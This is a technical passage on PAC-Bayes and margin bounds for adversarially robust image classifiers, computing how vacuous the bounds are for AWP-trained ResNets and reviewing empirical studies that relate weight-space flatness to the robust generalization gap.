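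They also leave out the remainder, which grows in proportion to the number of weights in the proof, although the $n^{-3/4}$ term is stated with that number held constant. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights, on 3,334 aircraft images and measured a trace of 3,678. With noise of $\sigma=0.01$, which they used in training, the remainder is above 250,000. Without the remainder, and with $M=1$, the square root is about $1.05\,r$, so it stays below 1 only if the network moves less than about 0.95 from its pretrained weights.

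The training method, noise stability optimization, averages the gradients at $w+u$ and $w-u$ for random noise $u$. This cancels the first-order effect of the noise, which would otherwise obscure the effect of curvature. Unlike the results for robust trace penalties, the results for this method include training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy can be calculated.

| Training method | Aircraft: train / test / gap | Indoor scenes: train / test / gap | Retina images: train / test / gap |
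|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 / 59.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 76.0 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 61.7 / 38.3 |
| One-sided noise | 98.4 / 60.4 / 38.0 | 99.0 / 76.3 / 22.7 | 100.0 / 62.3 / 37.7 |
| Paired noise | 95.8 / 62.3 / 33.5 | 95.7 / 77.4 / 18.3 | 100.0 / 66.6 / 33.4 |

Paired noise narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by five to seven points. The improvement came entirely from better test accuracy on the retina images, but mostly from lower training accuracy on the other two datasets.

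A lower trace usually went with better test accuracy. Of the five methods, paired noise gave the lowest trace on all six datasets and the highest accuracy on five of them. On the sixth, a set of object photographs called Caltech-256, ordinary training had both the highest trace (3,674) and the highest accuracy (80.0%), while paired noise had a trace of 2,958 and an accuracy of 78.1%.

One-sided and paired noise have the same average loss, so the PAC-Bayes argument supports both equally. But paired noise worked better even when Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same computation. They acknowledge that their bound applies to both methods and can distinguish them only after training, once someone has measured the Hessians.

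## How loose the bounds are when computed

The bound behind AWP and the margin bounds are both vacuous for the networks people train with AWP, but the margin bounds are far looser. With a good prior, the complexity term of the AWP bound is about 49, while the margin bounds on CIFAR-10 are in the billions. Some robust bounds fall below 1, and those described below do so because they bound an easier quantity or apply to a simpler model.

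### The AWP bound for a ResNet-18

In one setting, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* trains a PreAct ResNet-18 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with weight perturbations of up to $\gamma=0.005$ times the norm of the weights. The network's four stages of residual blocks contain about 0.15, 0.52, 2.10 and 8.39 million weights, and its first and last layers add about 7,000. The total number of weights $k$ is therefore about 11.2 million, and $\sqrt k$ is about 3,347.

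The complexity term is $4\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/\delta))/n}$, and with $\delta=0.05$ the logarithm is $\ln 2{,}000{,}000=14.5$. For $\alpha=0.005$, the constant printed in the paper, $1/(2\alpha)$, is 100, which gives

$$4\sqrt{\frac{100+14.5}{50{,}000}}=0.19$$

The correct constant, $1/(2\alpha^2)$, is 20,000, and the term becomes

$$4\sqrt{\frac{20{,}000+14.5}{50{,}000}}=2.53$$

So the bound is vacuous as soon as the KL divergence is right, even before adding the training error.

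The noise behind this figure is also 16.7 times as long as the weight vector, because a standard deviation of $0.005\|w\|$ in each of 11.2 million weights gives a noise vector of length $0.005\times3{,}347\,\|w\|$. A network with this much noise added to its weights would do little better than guess, with an error near 90% on ten classes. The KL divergence is still 20,000 because the trained weights lie $\|w\|/\sigma=200$ standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and the divergence is half the square of that distance.

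Noise as long as AWP's perturbation, with $\sigma=\gamma\|w\|/\sqrt k$, puts the trained weights about 670,000 standard deviations from the prior's centre, and

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{k}{2\gamma^2}=2.24\times10^{11},\qquad 4\sqrt{\frac{2.24\times10^{11}}{50{,}000}}\approx 8{,}470$$

If the total length of the noise is fixed, the noise on each weight must get smaller as the number of weights grows. The prior has the same variance as the noise, so it narrows around zero while the trained weights stay where they are.

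With the best prior variance, the KL divergence is only $\frac k2\ln(1+1/\gamma^2)=5.3\,k=5.93\times10^7$, and the complexity term falls to 138. The theorem of Foret and colleagues uses nearly this prior and has smaller constants, and it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(1+1.002/\gamma^2)+55+139}{49{,}999}}=48.7$$

where 55 and 139 are the terms for the confidence level and the grid of priors. The table collects these values. It leaves out the union bounds that the earlier rows would need for their weight-dependent priors, since these would add next to nothing.

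| Noise and prior | Noise length ÷ weight norm | KL divergence | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.005‖w‖, constant as printed | 16.7 | 100 | 0.19 |
| σ = 0.005‖w‖, correct constant | 16.7 | 20,000 | 2.53 |
| AWP's radius, prior of equal variance | 0.005 | 2.24 × 10¹¹ | 8,470 |
| AWP's radius, best prior variance | 0.005 | 5.93 × 10⁷ | 138 |
| AWP's radius, theorem of Foret and colleagues | 0.005 | about 5.9 × 10⁷ | 49 |

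The remaining KL divergence is 5.3 nats, or 7.6 bits, per weight, which is enough to specify each weight to within one part in 200 of its typical size. The total for the network is about 86 million bits. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes contain at most 166,000 bits, so the prior would have to put far more probability near the trained weights before a training set of this size could give a useful bound.

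CIFAR-10 would need about 119 million training images to bring the value of 49 down to 1. Doubling AWP's radius to 0.01, which the AWP paper uses in some experiments, lowers the value only to about 45.

The misprinted constant can seriously mislead a reader who mistakes $\alpha$ for AWP's $\gamma$, which is easy to do because both are fractions of the weight norm. The norm of the noise would then be only 0.5% of the weight norm, too little to change the robust training loss noticeably. The network's robust error on the training images was 16%, so the bound on its robust error for new images would be about $0.16+0.19=0.35$, or 35%, but its measured test error was 57%.

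### Could longer noise rescue the bound?

The PAC-Bayes theorem allows any noise level, so the noise need not be as short as AWP's perturbation. In the AWP paper, perturbing the weights of an adversarially trained network in random directions clearly increases robust loss only when the perturbation is as long as the weights. A worst-case perturbation half a percent as long raises the loss far more.

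When the noise vector is as long as the weight vector, the best prior gives a KL divergence of $\frac k2\ln2$, or 3.9 million, and the theorem of Foret and colleagues gives a complexity term of about 12.5. Even the sharpest square-root form used so far, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/(2n)}$, gives 6.2. Getting that term below 1 would take noise more than seven times as long as the weights, which would make the network's predictions worthless.

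The same measurement weakens the theoretical case for AWP. The theorem's flatness term is an average over random noise, and at AWP's own radius it is already close to zero in a network trained without AWP, so AWP has almost nothing to reduce. AWP lowers the worst-case term instead, but training error cannot change by more than 1, so AWP could lower a bound of about 49 by at most about 2%.

### Margin bounds on VGG networks

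For VGG-19 networks, Xiao and colleagues computed both their margin bound and the earlier bound for ordinary training. Both theorems leave a constant factor unspecified, but the computed bounds are so large that it hardly matters.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: measured gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Ordinary training: bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
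| Adversarial training: measured gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Adversarial training: bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

They give no value for the bound of Farnia and colleagues, which depends on the hard-to-verify minimum gradient norm $\kappa$.

On CIFAR-10, the robust bound is about 100 billion times the gap it is supposed to limit. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 1 would take roughly $10^{26}$ training images. Xiao and colleagues concede that such bounds are far too large in practice, including for ordinary training, and regard the problem as open.

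The bounds rank the gaps better than they estimate their size. Within each dataset, the adversarially trained network has the larger gap and the larger bound, and within each kind of training, the bounds rank the three datasets correctly. Of the 15 pairs among the six networks, the bounds order 13 correctly. But this is an easy test, because the datasets differ so much in difficulty and there is only one network for each combination of dataset and training method.

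The two wrongly ordered pairs show that the bound's size can be a very poor guide to the gap. Adversarial training on MNIST and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 produced almost the same gap, 9.67% and 9.21%, yet the CIFAR-10 bound is about 41,000 times larger. Ordinary training on CIFAR-100 also has a larger bound than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, even though its gap is less than half as large.

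The bound also misestimates how much the gap grows from ordinary to adversarial training. The gap grew by factors of 8.6, 5.6 and 3.3 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the bound grew by factors of 2.4, 45 and 49. The bound grew least on MNIST, where the gap grew most. One reason the bound can grow so much is that it multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. If the spectral norm of every layer in a 19-layer network rose by 22% and the margins stayed the same, the bound would be about 44 times larger, close to the 45-fold increase on CIFAR-10.

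### How bounds get below 1

In the square-root form $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/(2n)}$, the complexity term is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below $2n$. For CIFAR-10 this limit is 100,000 nats, or about 0.013 bits for each weight of a ResNet-18. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is far above this limit at any useful noise level, so getting a non-vacuous bound requires changing the posterior, the prior or the network.

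Zhang and Louis (2025) trace the main steps in *Position*, a critique of generalization measures for ordinary training. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks by optimizing the posterior. Later work added data-dependent priors (Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2020) or compressed the network (Lotfi et al., 2022). Optimizing the posterior sacrifices accuracy to lower the KL divergence, and the guarantee still covers only networks sampled from the posterior.

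A data-dependent prior can be close to the trained weights only if the remaining data change them little. Suppose half of CIFAR-10 is used to train the weights $w_0$ at the centre of the prior, and the other 25,000 images are used to compute the bound. If the prior and posterior have equal variances, the KL divergence is $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and has to stay below 50,000. If the noise has the same norm as AWP's perturbation, the second half of the data can move the weights by at most about 0.05% of their norm. With noise 60 times larger, the limit is about 2.8%. Either way, the bound is mostly a guarantee for the weights learned from the first half, which is why Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared such guarantees to a held-out test.

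Compression reduces the number of bits needed to describe the network. If a network had only 10,000 free parameters, noise of half a percent would add 5.3 natural units per parameter, or 53,000 in total, and the complexity term for CIFAR-10 would be 0.73. Coarser rounding, to two bits per parameter, would lower the term to 0.37. However, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may fit the training data much less well than the original.

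For robust error, Xiao and colleagues cite a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound by Mustafa and colleagues (2023) that applies to stochastic neural networks, meaning networks with random weights. With such a network it matters whether the attacker knows the weights drawn for a given prediction. An attacker who chooses the altered image after seeing them can do at least as much damage as one who must choose before:

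$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{x'}\ \ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

Applied to the robust loss, the standard PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the right-hand side, so it applies to both attackers, but not to the trained network $f_w$ itself.

### An average over attacks

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Viallard, Vidot and colleagues replace the worst-case alteration with a random one. They study majority votes on two-class problems. Each voter $h$ gives an image a number between −1 and 1, the posterior $Q$ sets the voters' weights, and the vote $H_Q$ is the sign of the weighted average of these numbers.

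For every image they choose a probability distribution over allowed alterations. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the vote errs on a new image with one alteration $e$ drawn from this distribution:

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}=\Pr\big(H_Q(x+e)\ne y\big)$$

Since one draw can easily miss the harmful alterations, they also define an averaged-max risk, the probability that at least one of $m$ independent draws causes an error:

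$$A_m=\Pr\big(H_Q(x+e_j)\ne y\ \text{for some } j\le m\big)$$

The averaged risk and the averaged-max risk $A_m$ are both at most the usual robust error. As $m$ grows, $A_m$ rises towards the robust error, but it stays below it if the distribution misses some harmful alterations. Suppose 1% of the draws fool the vote on every image. The averaged risk is then 0.01, the averaged-max risk with 100 draws is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$, and the robust error is 1.

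An upper bound on either averaged risk is therefore not an upper bound on the robust error. Viallard and colleagues show that the robust error is at most $R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ plus the total variation distance between two distributions of altered examples, that of the sampled examples and that of the true worst-case ones. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance can easily be close to 1, in which case the inequality gives no useful guarantee. For a single image with 100 equally likely alterations, one of them the worst, the distance is 0.99. Computing it on real images would also require finding the worst alterations.

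Their bound for the averaged risk concerns the voters' average loss, $\bar R$, and the vote's risk is at most twice that. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\bar R_{\mathrm{train}}\,\big\|\,\bar R_{\mathrm{new}}\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

This form is tighter than the square-root form when errors are rare. With 5,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$, a training loss of 0.01 and a posterior equal to the prior, it limits the average loss on new images to 0.018, compared with 0.044 for the square-root form. The number of alterations per image doesn't appear in the bound because alterations of the same image are not independent, so drawing more of them adds no new examples.

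Viallard and colleagues used differentiable decision trees as the voters. They tested them on six two-class tasks, such as telling a 1 from a 7 or a coat from a shirt, taken from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They trained the trees and the prior on about 7,000 images, and trained the posterior on another 5,000 by minimizing the bound. To produce a random attack, they ran projected gradient descent against the vote weighted by the prior, then added 100 draws of slight uniform noise.

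The table gives their results for 1 against 7 with changes of Euclidean size up to 1. Here each tree votes −1 or 1.

| Defence in training | Attack | Averaged risk: test / bound | Averaged-max risk: test / bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.005 / 0.017 | 0.005 / 0.099 |
| None | Gradient attack | 0.263 / 0.577 | 0.325 / 0.801 |
| Uniform noise | Gradient attack | 0.151 / 0.355 | 0.190 / 0.531 |
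| Gradient attack | Gradient attack | 0.021 / 0.065 | 0.025 / 0.143 |

All of these bounds are below 1, although 0.577 and 0.801 exceed the 0.5 error of a coin toss on two classes. The last row is the most useful because it shows that training on attacked images lowered both the error and the bound. The bound ranks the three defences correctly against the gradient attack. The margin bounds might also have done so, but the values here are small enough to be informative.

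The averaged-max bound has an extra term for how much the trees disagree about which alteration is most harmful. When the trees gave graded votes between −1 and 1, this term raised the value in the last row from 0.143 to 1.389, though the measured risk barely changed. Whether the bound is vacuous can therefore depend on how it is computed, even when the classifier is almost the same.

Viallard and colleagues also measured the error under an ordinary gradient attack, without the added noise. In the last row it was 0.028, well below the bound of 0.065. They take this as evidence that their bounds give useful guarantees for the usual robust error, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold for that error. Without a defence, the ordinary attack gave an error of 0.245, less than the averaged risk of 0.263. The true worst case can't be smaller than an average over allowed alterations,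 so either the attack missed some harmful alterations or the added noise took some images slightly outside the allowed distance.

The attack distribution is also fixed in advance, using attacks on the prior's vote, whereas a real attacker would target the final vote. A held-out test would have given a stronger guarantee for this kind of averaged risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of 0.021 on 5,000 fresh images would limit the error of a fixed vote to about 0.038.

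### Whether looseness matters

A bound of 49 guarantees nothing about a network's error, but it could still rank networks correctly. In the AWP bound with relative noise, the complexity term is the same for every ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their ranking therefore depends only on the robust training error of the noisy copies of each network or, in AWP's version, on the error at the worst shifted weights.

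Two networks with bounds of 49.1 and 49.5 can each have any true error from 0 to 1, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network with the lower bound to have the lower error. Any evidence that the flatter network generalizes better has to come from testing trained networks.

In other PAC-Bayes measures the complexity term does vary from one network to the next, and then looseness can swamp the differences that matter. Zhang and Louis tested many such measures in ordinary training. One of them is

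$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac n\delta+10}$$

which is close to the complexity term behind AWP before the step that ties $\sigma$ to $\|w\|$. They trained networks on 10,000 images and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. A good measure should rise as the labels get worse. With the optimizer Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7. With stochastic gradient descent at the same rate, it stayed between about 12 and 13. Changing the optimizer therefore moved the measure several times as much as corrupting the labels did. Anyone comparing a network trained with Adam on corrupted labels with one trained by gradient descent on clean labels would draw the wrong conclusion.

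For a ResNet-50 with fixed training settings, the same measure gave nearly identical values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors clearly differed. The spectral bound of Xiao and colleagues instead varies too much, differing by a factor of 100,000 or more between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Weight scale causes some of this trouble. Zhang and Louis prove that, in a network whose normalization layers cancel the scale of the weights, a suitable schedule of growing learning rates can make the weights arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes at each step. A measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then grows without limit while the test error stays the same. The AWP bound with relative noise avoids this problem, but only with a complexity term that can't distinguish between such networks.

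Zhang and Louis quantify instability by comparing pairs of training runs whose test errors differ by at most a small amount, such as one percentage point, and taking the median difference in the logarithm of the measure. A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with similar test errors. They then subtract the variation from the random seed alone. Their runs covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules. Norm-based measures and the standard PAC-Bayes measures scored badly, whereas a measure based on the number of weights scored a perfect zero. But the number of weights is the same in any two ResNet-18s, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer a measure.

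Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, since optimizers do affect generalization. They object only to large swings in the measure when the test error hardly changes. Their experiments don't include adversarial training, where the choice of training method can change the robust test error a great deal. A measure suited to judging AWP would have to reflect those changes but stay stable when a different optimizer barely affects the error, which is a stricter demand than ranking datasets by difficulty.

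A tight bound can fail this test completely. The one Zhang and Louis prefer is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. If the posterior is the prior restricted to the networks that fit, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of this probability. For example, if the probability is $e^{-1000}$ for 10,000 images, the KL divergence is 1,000 and the kl form of the bound limits the error to 0.096. In their experiments, this kind of bound was non-vacuous, ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the decline in error as the training set grew.

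The bound that Zhang and Louis compute depends only on the data and the architecture, so its value is the same whatever optimizer or learning rate produced the network. A robust version built the same way would give the same value for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with or without AWP, so it couldn't explain any difference between the two networks. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this limitation and add that their way of computing the bound treats the network as a Gaussian process, an approximation that misses how networks learn features.

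The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are tight for another reason. Zhang and Louis split these bounds into their parts and found that most of the value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the number of training images until it tracked that network's test error. The KL divergence stayed almost flat as the training set grew and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that such a bound may measure the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes.

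A robust compression bound could be misleading in the same way if used to judge AWP. Rounding shifts the weights slightly, and AWP trains a network to tolerate small shifts, so its compressed copy might keep more of its robustness on the training images. The bound would then favour AWP even if the original network's robust generalization gap had not changed.

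## Flatness and the robust gap across many trained models

If the PAC-Bayes argument for AWP is right, flatter networks should have smaller robust generalization gaps. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tested this by training networks in different ways and measuring their flatness and robust gaps. Their results range from a strong relation in the predicted direction to a relation in the opposite direction. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured flatness and which networks they compared.

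### Loss curves for five training methods

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plots the robust loss along a random direction $d$ in weight space:

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)$$

The direction $d$ is Gaussian noise, rescaled so that each filter (the weights that compute one output channel) has the same norm in $d$ as in $w$. At $\alpha=1$ the shift therefore has the same norm as the weights. In a flat network the curve stays low on both sides of $\alpha=0$. Ten random directions gave curves of similar shape.

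The attack has to run again at every point of the curve. For a linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$, the positive example $x=(2,1)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the worst altered input is $(1.7,0.6)$, with a margin of 7.5. If the weights shift to $(5,0)$, the worst input becomes $(1.5,1)$ and the margin is still 7.5. But the margin on the old input rises to 8.5, so reusing that input makes the shift appear to help. A reused input can never have a higher loss than the new worst one. According to the AWP paper, this is why the two earlier studies that reused altered images did not find the link.

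The comparison across methods used a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and covered plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART (which gives misclassified examples more weight), RST (which adds unlabelled images with guessed labels) and early stopping, which keeps the weights from around epoch 100 instead of epoch 200. The other four all had a smaller gap and a flatter curve than plain adversarial training, and the smaller a method's gap, the flatter its curve. Early stopping had the smallest gap and the flattest curve but not the highest test robustness, because it reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, 20 points less than the full run.

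The AWP paper compares only five networks and judges their flatness by eye. The comparison also can't separate flatness from how closely each network fits its training images, because changing the training method affects both.

### A flatness measure that rescaling can't change

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness numerically instead of relying on plots of the loss, partly because the plots can mislead. Training with smaller batches or with the Adam optimizer made their networks more robust, even though the loss curves looked less flat.

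Their average-case measure, like the bound's flatness term, is the mean rise in robust loss under random weight shifts $v$. As in AWP, the radius is relative to each layer's weights, $\|v_l\|\le\xi\|w_l\|$. They averaged over 1,000 test images and ten random shifts with $\xi=0.5$, so each layer's shift could be up to half as long as its weights. The worst-case measure takes the maximum over $v$ instead of the average. They estimated it separately for each batch of 128 images, searching for the weight shift and the altered images together. The loss rises much faster in the worst-case directions, so the radius is far smaller, 0.00075 in the main text and 0.003 in the supplement. On both measures, a low value means a flat network.

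Curvature depends on the scale of the weights, as in the linear models with weights $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$. If multiplying all the weights by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, then $\rho(cw)=\rho(w)$, and differentiating twice with respect to $w$ gives $c^2H(cw)=H(w)$. Doubling the weights therefore divides every curvature, and so the trace of the Hessian, by four. A relative radius doubles too, so the product of the curvature and the squared radius stays the same.

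Stutz and colleagues checked this by rescaling the convolutional layers of a trained ResNet-18. The batch normalization after each of these layers cancels the rescaling.

| Convolutional weights | Robust test error (%) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 60.9 | 1.36 | 6.50 | 7,936 |
| Unchanged | 61.0 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 1,990 |
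| Doubled | 61.0 | 1.27 | 6.49 | 505 |

The eigenvalue, computed for the ordinary loss, changes by almost exactly the predicted factor of four. The flatness measures barely change, and Stutz and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random sampling. A radius for each layer also cancels rescaling between layers, but not the rescaling of a single ReLU unit, because that changes the layers' norms by a different factor from the unit's weights.

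The largest eigenvalue was also an unreliable measure across training methods. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat minima, gave an eigenvalue of 5,773, nearly three times that of plain adversarial training. But its network was one of the flattest by the average-case measure, and its robust test error was four points lower.

### A strong relation with the test loss

Stutz and colleagues trained more than 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, mostly by changing one part of a standard recipe at a time. They varied the training method, learning rate schedule, batch size, weight decay and activation function. They also tried label noise, label smoothing, weight clipping and AutoAugment, which distorts the training images heavily. By default they didn't stop training early.

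Average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images, compared with 0.54 for worst-case flatness. The average in the PAC-Bayes theorem therefore correlated more strongly with robust loss than the maximum that AWP targets. The correlation for average-case flatness fell to 0.27 when flatness was measured on the ordinary loss, so the measurement has to include the attack.

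The table shows nine of the networks, with robust error against AutoAttack in percent.

| Training | Test error | Training error | Gap | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 6.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 56.2 | 30.0 | 26.2 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
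| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 40.9 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 12.5 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 60.0 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 53.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 10.7 | 52.1 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

AWP's network was flatter than the plain one on both measures, but several methods that don't perturb the weights reached lower worst-case values. In plots along adversarial directions, the AWP network looked particularly sharp. With a perturbation radius of 0.001, AWP gave a worst-case value of 13.82, twice that of plain adversarial training, yet the robust test error still fell by four points. Some of this may be chance, since retraining the plain network changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1. Still, AWP can improve robustness without lowering the quantity it is meant to minimize, which is a problem for the theory.

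A PAC-Bayes bound limits the gap in robust error, not the test loss. To see whether the relation survives this change of target, one can use Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0.6 when about 80% of the pairs agree. In the main results table of Stutz and colleagues, which has 19 networks and therefore 171 pairs, flatter networks tend to have smaller robust gaps. The rankings by average-case flatness and by gap agree on 142 pairs and disagree on 27, so $\tau=0.67$. For worst-case flatness, $\tau=0.44$.

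Confidence explains part of the relation between flatness and test loss. If a network's scores all double, its predictions and its error stay the same. But on images it gets wrong, the cross-entropy roughly doubles, and so does the amount it changes when the weights shift. Networks that are very confident in their mistakes will therefore have both a high test loss and a high flatness value. Label smoothing, for example, lowers confidence. Compared with plain adversarial training, it cut the robust test loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and the average-case flatness value from 1.21 to 0.65, but the gap in robust error was slightly larger. Stutz and colleagues point out that lowering the loss does little for the error while the loss is above about 2.3, the loss of a uniform guess among ten classes.

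They also measured eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, all of which had used early stopping. These networks were generally flatter and more robust than the ones they had trained themselves, which they take as confirmation. Within the group of eight, however, the network with the lower robust test loss was the sharper one in 23 of the 28 pairs. The flatter network had the smaller gap in robust error in 13 pairs and the larger gap in 14. Eight networks with different architectures are weak evidence, but they suggest that average-case flatness mainly separates networks that have overfitted from those that haven't.

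### Rank correlations over 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran a much larger comparison. They varied eight settings on CIFAR-10:

- architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two wide residual networks)
- training method (ordinary, plain adversarial, TRADES or MART)
- number of attack steps in training (1 or 10)
- optimizer (with or without AWP)
- batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
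- data augmentation (with or without)
- extra data (with or without)
- early stopping (with or without)

Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so the combinations come to 1,344 networks, 192 of them trained without adversarial examples. The robust gaps, measured with ten-step projected gradient descent, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeded 65% on the test images.

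Kim and colleagues computed about two dozen measures on the training images and correlated each with the gap using Kendall's $\tau$. Their PAC-Bayes flatness is $1/\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the largest noise level at which the average error rises by less than 0.1. Estimated sharpness is the rise in cross-entropy after one gradient step of length 0.1 in weight space. Average-case flatness follows the definition of Stutz and colleagues, again with $\xi=0.5$. The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

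The table gives $\tau$ for all the networks, for those with an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, and within groups of networks whose cross-entropies differ by at most 0.1. The input gradient norm uses unaltered images, and the two norm products use no images.

| Measure | All networks | Cross-entropy at most 1.5 | Cross-entropy nearly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
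| Probability margin | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |

For the three flatness measures, a positive value means that sharper networks have larger gaps, as the PAC-Bayes argument predicts. Only PAC-Bayes flatness has a clearly positive value over all networks. The value for average-case flatness, which did very well in 2021, is negative.

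A single correlation over so many networks can mislead when one setting affects both the flatness measure and the robust gap. Kim and colleagues therefore also report two conditional versions. The first, $\psi$, varies one setting at a time. For batch size, it computes $\tau$ over each group of four networks that differ only in batch size, then averages over all combinations of the other settings. The second, $\pi$, holds one setting fixed. For batch size, it computes $\tau$ over all networks trained with batches of 32, does the same for 64, 128 and 256, and averages the four values.

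The product of Frobenius norms shows why $\pi$ is useful. Its logarithm is roughly 50 to 100 for a ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for the smaller of the two wide networks, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects their size. With the architecture fixed, $\tau$ rises from 0.18 to 0.37. The product of spectral norms, which is part of Xiao and colleagues' bound, has a $\tau$ of only 0.03 even with the architecture fixed, but it leaves out the margins that the bound divides by.

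For PAC-Bayes flatness, $\psi$ ranges from 0.50 to 0.82 and $\pi$ from 0.30 to 0.63. The lowest $\pi$ occurs when the number of attack steps is fixed, which suggests that differences between one-step and ten-step training account for a good part of the overall 0.59.

### What remains of the 0.59

Most of the correlation for PAC-Bayes flatness comes from networks that aren't robust at all. A network trained without adversarial examples errs on nearly every attacked image, in both training and testing, so its gap is close to zero. Because its error is already near 1, no amount of weight noise can raise it by another 0.1, so $1/\sigma'$ is close to zero as well. Such networks have a low measure and a small gap for reasons unrelated to generalization. In the scatter plot of Kim and colleagues, the non-robust networks have values below 5 and the robust ones above 5.

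(This also settles an inconsistency in the paper, whose text describes a higher value as flatter. By the formula, a higher value means that less noise is enough to raise the error, so the network is sharper, and the scatter plot fits the formula.)

When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.26. When they compared networks with nearly equal cross-entropy, it was −0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across the groups. The predicted relation therefore disappears among networks that fit their training images about equally well.

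Cross-entropy makes such a difference partly because the gap is defined as robust test error minus robust training error. If two networks both have a robust test error of 50% but have robust training errors of 10% and 40%, their gaps are 40 and 10 points, purely because the first network fits its training images better. Cross-entropy on attacked training images follows the training error closely, so its correlation of −0.78 with the gap is not very surprising. The same applies to the probability margin.

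Holding cross-entropy fixed is a strict test, because it also removes any effect flatness has on the gap by keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely. But a gap that shrinks only because the network fits less is of limited use. The bound is interesting for AWP only if flatter networks also have lower test error at a given training error, and these data give no evidence that they do.

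Flatness may still help predict the gap when combined with other measures. A linear model that predicted the gap from cross-entropy alone had an average $\tau$ of 0.72 over five held-out parts of the data. Adding the input gradient norm raised it to 0.77, and adding a PAC-Bayes flatness measure raised it to 0.81. These gains are no larger than the variation between the five parts.

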